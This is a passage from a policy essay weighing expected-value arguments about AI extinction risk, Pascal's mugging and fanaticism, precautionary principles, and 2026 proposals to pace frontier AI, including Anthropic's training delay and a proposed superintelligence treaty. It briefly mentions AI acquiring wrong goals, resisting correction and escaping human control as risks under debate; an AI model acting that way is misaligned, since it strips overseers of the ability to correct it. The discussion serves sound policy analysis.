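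This is a strong objection to treating the 5% in the sceptic's example as a measurement. Both that figure and the sceptic's 95% confidence are guesses. The table shows the effect of changing both while keeping the risk at one in a million if the argument is sound.

| Confidence in the sceptical argument | 5% risk if it is wrong | 1% risk if it is wrong | 0.1% risk if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
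| 95% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government cannot use such estimates to decide how much to spend. But even the lowest figure implies an expected loss of 16,000 lives and is 20 times Price's limit. The risk therefore deserves some attention even if the guesses are very inaccurate.

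Ord and colleagues suggest relying less on guesses by asking how low the risk would have to be for people to accept it. Suppose we would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives from AI. With 8 billion people at stake, the overall risk must then be below one in 8 million. A sceptic who admits a 5% chance of being wrong would have to show that the chance of catastrophe, if they are wrong, is below one in 400,000. Pointing out that nobody can estimate that chance reliably does not show that it is this low.

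In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of numbers in policy. She replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but one that different readers will understand differently. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Metaculus users gave a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and a 70% chance on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. The example makes forecasts about AI look more reliable than it should, since wars are common and this question had an answer within weeks. Her better point is that numbers let people say in advance how much a particular event, such as a major cyberattack by AI, would change their minds.

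Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that anyone who wants restrictions must therefore justify them. Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the danger aside, because wrongly ignoring it would be so much worse than wrongly worrying about it.

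Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how institutions choose which errors to accept. An emergency department accepts many false alarms to avoid sending a heart-attack patient home, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. Price thinks about AI as a hospital would, and Narayanan and Kapoor think about restrictions as a court would. Both can be right about different measures, because testing models for dangerous abilities is more like examining a patient, while banning people from building them is more like convicting a defendant.

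Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on the essay at AI Snake Oil, agreed but asked whether the policies shouldn't also work if the risk is high. He also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor confidently predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. That prediction needs evidence as much as the ones they criticise.

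Bengio stands between the two sides. He accepts that nobody has a quantitative model of the danger and that polls of experts are not enough to determine policy. But he thinks the polls are worth heeding, and that arguments about how AI could acquire dangerous goals also count, even though nobody can turn them into precise numbers.

### Pascal's mugging

Critics often say that the precautionary argument would justify almost anything if somebody imagined a terrible enough disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use secret powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. You think the threat is absurd, but you cannot rule it out. If you give it one chance in a quadrillion, and the stranger threatens 10¹⁸ people, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 lives. Apparently you should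 pay, and if you still hesitate, the stranger can threaten more people.

Nick Bostrom's 2009 paper "Pascal's Mugging" tells a similar story with a promised reward. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss.

A 0.25% risk of losing everyone now alive is very different from the stranger's threat, because the expected loss of 20 million lives is based on the world's actual population, not on a number of victims that the stranger can make as large as he likes. People also take risks of this size seriously elsewhere. Few would fly with an airline whose planes crashed on one flight in 400. Bengio makes the same reply using the survey median of 5%, which he says is far too high for a fair comparison with Pascal's wager.

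A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a trillion, rather than 0.25%, needs a more reliable argument than any we have about the future of a new technology. At one in a trillion, the expected loss would be less than a hundredth of one life, and anyone who cares only about people now living could reasonably ignore it. But if the risk would be 5% in a world where the sceptical argument was wrong, the chance that it is wrong could be no higher than one in 50 billion. The sceptic could also reach one in a trillion by claiming a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe even then.

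The stranger could try the same reasoning, since nobody can be sure to one part in a trillion that the secret powers don't exist. Ord and colleagues answer a version of this worry, in which dropping a pencil might destroy the world. We cannot completely rule that out, but we have just as much reason to fear that *not* dropping it would destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. The stranger's threat can be treated similarly, because a being with such powers might as easily punish people who pay.

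This reply works for AI only if there is more reason to expect disaster from one course of action than from another. People who fear AI have described how training could produce the wrong goals and why a capable system might resist correction. Those mechanisms are uncertain, but nobody has described similar ones for pencils. Cowen's warning that holding back is also dangerous is therefore a more serious challenge than the mugging, because it casts doubt on which course is riskier.

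Tiny probabilities still matter here, because a decision should be judged by how much it would change the risk, and that change can be far smaller than the risk itself. A treaty among the main AI powers might remove a large part of a 0.25% risk, but one person's choice of career might reduce it by only one part in a billion, for an expected benefit of 0.02 lives. To justify giving up a great deal for that benefit, a person must either claim a bigger effect or count future people as well as those now living.

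### Tiny chances of enormous value

Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with the mugger's reasoning. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and reducing the probability by a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 exchanges you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

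Each exchange looks good because it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, but the final ticket seems much worse than the one you started with. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices has one of three unattractive features.

On a *reckless* theory, every exchange in the series is worth making, so any certain good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. On a *timid* theory, some exchange in the series is not worth making, so a slightly greater risk is sometimes not worth taking, however much larger the prize. The remaining option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. One could then approve of each exchange without approving of the series as a whole.

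Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for the reckless answer. He uses "fanaticism" as a technical term for the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however small, there is some larger benefit for which a gamble at that probability would be better than the certain benefit. He illustrates it with a choice between giving $2,000 to one of two charities. The first will certainly save a person from malaria. The second will study how to run minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future, and has an almost negligible chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson's own intuition is against the second charity, but he argues that rejecting fanaticism has even worse consequences than accepting it.

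One of these consequences is that, to choose between the charities, we might have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived, although nothing we do can affect them. If we avoid fanaticism by saying that value has an upper limit, extra happy lives add less and less as the total approaches it, so how much a new life adds depends on how many happy lives there have already been. Wilkinson also distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities. He cites research in which jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was one in 100 or one in a million.

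Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examined the arguments that rely on distant events, and Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, has since defended his version of the argument against Russell's objections. Beckstead and Thomas do not endorse any of the three answers, and add that, according to a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any finite good.

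The precautionary argument does not depend on philosophers solving this problem. A person who ignores every probability below one in a million, which is a fairly timid rule, must still consider a risk of 0.25%. Even the lowest figure in the table above is twice that threshold.

Fanaticism also does not reliably favour caution. If value has no upper limit, a tiny chance that AI brings a vast enough paradise could outweigh a large risk of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds something similar in an economic model of a government that tries to maximise human welfare. If the satisfaction people get from wealth has a ceiling, the government will pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction and may prefer not to build transformative AI at all. If there is no ceiling, the prospect of unlimited abundance can justify taking the risk, although the government would still pay a lot to reduce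 it.

### What depends on future people

Bostrom has estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth if it remains habitable for another billion years. Counting them makes extinction more than a million times as bad as the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive. Many readers are unwilling to count people who may never exist, so it matters which conclusions depend on counting them.

The malaria charity is a demanding standard because it saves lives very cheaply. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that preventing the death of one young child cost about $3,710. Suppose a safety measure would remove a hundredth of the risk from AI. If the total risk is 0.25%, the measure would save 200,000 lives on average, counting only people alive today, so it would be at least as good a use of money as malaria nets at any price up to about $740 million. If the total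 risk is one in a million, the maximum price falls to about $300,000, and at one in a trillion it is 30 cents.

People can support substantial spending on AI safety without caring about the distant future, as long as the risk is around 0.25% and the spending reduces it. Governments routinely pay far more than $3,710 to save a life, so they could justify spending more. With 10¹⁶ future people included, the same measure would be worth about $370,000 even if the risk were one in a trillion, but the argument would then depend on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

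Some stronger claims also depend on counting future people. One is that preventing extinction should come before every other cause. Another is that a disaster that kills everyone is vastly worse than one that kills 99% of people and lets the survivors rebuild. If we count only people alive at the time, the first disaster is about 1% worse than the second.

The calculation for people alive today assumes that a catastrophe would come within their lifetimes, so someone who expects dangerous AI only in the next century would have to count people not yet born. It also measures harm in deaths, and so leaves out a future in which everybody survives but permanently loses control to machines or to a few people who own them. Someone could think that outcome terrible without counting future people, because those who lost their freedom would include people alive now.

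Counting only the living can also weaken the case for caution. People who are seriously ill today may gain nothing from an AI that arrives safely in 30 years, and might reasonably accept some extra danger for an earlier cure. Bengio would rather find the cure for cancer a little later than risk everyone's life and freedom. That choice is much easier to make if future generations count as well as today's patients.

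## What precaution would cost and which measures sceptics accept

People who agree that a risk deserves attention can still disagree about what to do. A safety test that costs a few million dollars is easy to justify, but banning the most advanced AI research for decades could lead to deaths by delaying medical discoveries. The choice depends on how much each measure would reduce the risk and how much expense and harm it would cause.

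### Why "better safe than sorry" is not enough

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the strongest objection to precautionary rules in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He objects to a strict version, under which regulators must restrict an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm, and whoever wants to go ahead bears the burden of proof. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed to a milder rule, that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

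He argues that this rule "leads in no direction at all", because precautions create risks too. A government that keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. A rule against creating any risk therefore forbids both approving the drug and banning it.

Sunstein thinks the strong rule seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind, and focus on how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is. They also tend to assume that nature is benign and to forget the side effects of regulation. These habits could make people too afraid of AI, because a machine that turns on its makers is easy to picture, while nobody will know which patients would have lived if AI had found a cure five years sooner. They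 could also make people complacent, because no AI has caused a catastrophe for them to remember.

The most obvious drawback of slowing AI down is that it would delay medical progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei runs an AI company, which is a reason to discount his forecast somewhat, but even a small part of that progress would save many lives.

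Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI would prevent 5 million deaths a year once it arrived, so that a year's delay would mean 5 million more deaths. With 8 billion people at stake, the delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 5 million/8 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% should accept the delay if it would remove more than an eightieth of that risk, while someone who puts it at 0.25% should accept only if it would remove more than a quarter. If the risk is one in a million, the delay would not be justified even if it removed the whole risk. Counting future generations would make the case for delay much stronger.

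A country that slows down alone could also lose its lead to a less careful rival. Restrictions can concentrate power, because governments have to monitor who uses large computers, and big companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one. Preparing for AGI might also take money and attention from work on present harms, though the evidence that this happens is weak.

### When extra caution makes sense

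Sunstein accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation, and he does not conclude that governments should wait for proof of harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes two narrower principles. If a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. If the worst case would be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against it. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the option as a premium that people pay to stay flexible while they learn more.

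*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for its principle. The first is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of enormous losses. The second is that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and whose benefits come much later. The third is the difference between risk, where one can give probabilities, and uncertainty, where one cannot.

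AI meets most of these conditions. Extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably estimate its probability, which makes it an uncertainty in Sunstein's sense. Researchers can also learn a good deal by waiting. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the dangers of AI on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from the models about what goes wrong.

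The main difficulty is that delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance by giving a rival a permanent lead. Sunstein's narrower principles therefore favour measures that sacrifice little and keep choices open over a long halt.

A simple model shows how little belief an option requires. Suppose it costs k to prepare a way of slowing AI down. With probability q, later evidence will show that the danger is serious, and slowing down will then prevent a loss L at a cost C. The preparation is worthwhile if

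q × (L − C) > k.

A sceptic who thinks there is only a 1% chance of needing the option to slow AI down should still pay to prepare it if its benefit in an emergency would be more than 100 times the cost of preparation. This assumes that evidence of the emergency arrives in time and that governments do not slow AI down without good reason.

### Measures that need little belief in the danger

The table ranks some of the main proposals by how much a supporter has to believe about the danger from advanced AI.

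| Measure | What a supporter has to believe | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, outside testing, better cyber and biological defences | AI can cause accidents or help criminals | Money, staff time and some loss of secrecy |
| Government power to block a model | Some models may be too dangerous to use, and officials can tell which | Delays, and mistaken or political decisions |
| Developing ways to slow AI later | Slowing down may become necessary | Research and diplomacy, and the chance that governments misuse the tools |
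| A waiting period before a new model helps build the next one | AI research could accelerate faster than safety work | Slower progress and a smaller lead over rivals |
| A pause, or a treaty banning superintelligence | The danger is substantial, safety work needs years, and other countries would comply | Lost benefits and intrusive monitoring |

Narayanan and Kapoor favour the measures in the first row, which they describe as building resilience. They want society to get better at preventing and recovering from harm caused by AI, whatever AI turns out to be capable of. In their original essay on AI as a normal technology, they supported incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems, and helping defenders such as software developers to use AI. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everybody.

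Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents support several of the same measures. The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, describes its disagreement with them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements about what AI cannot do no longer matter.

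Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The evaluators would be outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) supports all three requirements on behalf of the AI Futures Project.

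Sceptics can accept these measures because most would be useful even if AGI never arrived. Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who finds that far-fetched can still want better computer security, because human criminals also break into computers. Faster vaccine production would help against a natural pandemic as well as an engineered one.

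Sceptics can also easily accept liability, since a company pays only if it causes harm. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. Both think liability is not enough without regulation. One reason is that no company could compensate the victims of an extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit is least effective at deterring the worst harms.

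Giving governments the power to block a model requires more belief in the danger. Amodei would let them stop companies from training a model, using it internally or selling it. Lifland agrees but expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. A sceptic could reasonably worry that officials would use this power against companies they disliked.

### Preparing to slow down later

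In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that later reached 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research in case that became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among the signatories.

Their argument closely resembles Sunstein's case for an option. AI capabilities might advance faster than people can understand or control them, so society may need more time. But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist.

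The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists several quick objections to the industry's letter. Critics suspected the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competition, and thought the letter was naive about China. They also asked why the companies wanted Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points to an answer to that last question. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down. An executive could therefore sincerely want a rule that the company would not follow alone, though an insincere executive could use the same reasoning as an excuse.

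The worry about China is a good reason to develop ways to verify other countries' compliance before anyone slows down. Even some supporters are cautious. Commenting on the letter, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

Amodei has since proposed that a company that trains a significantly more capable model should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, where a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months. The delay was small because researchers could keep using the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse.

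Lifland got similar results. In his modelling, waiting 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's four months is about a third of the shorter period.

### What Anthropic's delay cost and achieved

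Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no security incident had prompted it.

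The company gave up some research time for the delay, moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Its existing products stayed on sale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence of what a delay costs, but it suggests that a company can slow down a little without alarming its shareholders.

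The six-week delay also did little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the median postponement was only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay, because research continued while the training run was on hold. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects a longer postponement from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. If Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over its research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later.

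These figures measure only time, and they come from a model that badly underestimated the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Amodei said the aims were to improve the next model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the company has succeeded, but success could make the delay worth much more than three days.

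A voluntary delay is also weak because the company chooses its length and rivals do not have to follow, as was the case with Anthropic's. When AI companies slowed some of their work after the summer's security incidents, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not decisions each company made as it went along.

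### Pauses and treaties

The AI Futures Project would go much further. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

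Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he thinks people can build it safely. He and Lifland therefore disagree more about how long the safety work will take and whether China would cooperate than about whether AI is dangerous.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that shows what a ban would involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, released in January 2025. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and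 monitoring.

Since better methods can make AI more capable without larger training runs, the treaty would also restrict some research. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI models.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating some risk of authoritarianism, though they think the present course creates more. They also acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

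A halt this long is hard to justify without believing that the danger is large. If each year without more advanced AI led to 5 million deaths, as in the earlier example, a 20-year ban would lead to 100 million. To save more lives than that, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could justify the ban if it removed more than a quarter of that risk, but someone who puts it at 0.25% could not justify even a ban that worked perfectly, unless they also counted future generations.

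People can have reasons other than extinction to support a halt, as Scher and colleagues point out. A sceptic might want one to prevent mass unemployment, or conflict between countries racing to build AI. *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has been pushing for a ban on developing superintelligence. These other reasons for a halt would need their own comparison of costs and benefits, and they might justify narrower measures instead, such as support for people who lose their jobs.

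### The alliance against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February.

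The signatories come from almost every side of the debate about AGI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Steven Pinker signed, although he considers most doom scenarios preposterous, and so did Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of doom at 99%. Other signatories include Gary Marcus, who has repeatedly predicted that progress would stall; Max Tegmark, a physicist who has campaigned for years about the danger from advanced AI; Émile Torres, who compares belief in AGI to a religion; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

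They could agree partly because the statement attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic, so a person could sign without believing it. A signer could object that Anthropic is making a real danger worse, or that it is using an imaginary one to gain power. The alliance is therefore good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond people who fear extinction, but not that Pinker has moved closer to Yampolskiy's view of the risk.

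In the statement, the signatories urge people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" but propose no law, so they don't have to agree about what governments should do either. The statement did not stop the share sale, which raised more than $81 billion and was the largest ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

The statement also shows that people who want AI to slow down can distrust each other. Amodei and other Anthropic leaders had signed the July letter about pacing, but some critics doubt that they mean it. After Anthropic called for a global way to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who later signed the November statement, told Scientific American that Amodei probably wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The six-week delay is some evidence against this, though a company could accept a delay that short and still mean to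 win the race.

The agreement on outside testing and incident reporting is more useful. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lifland disagree about where AI is heading, but they support some of the same measures, and a government could enact those without first deciding who is right. A harder test of the November coalition would be whether Pinker, Tegmark and Verdon would all support the same bill.
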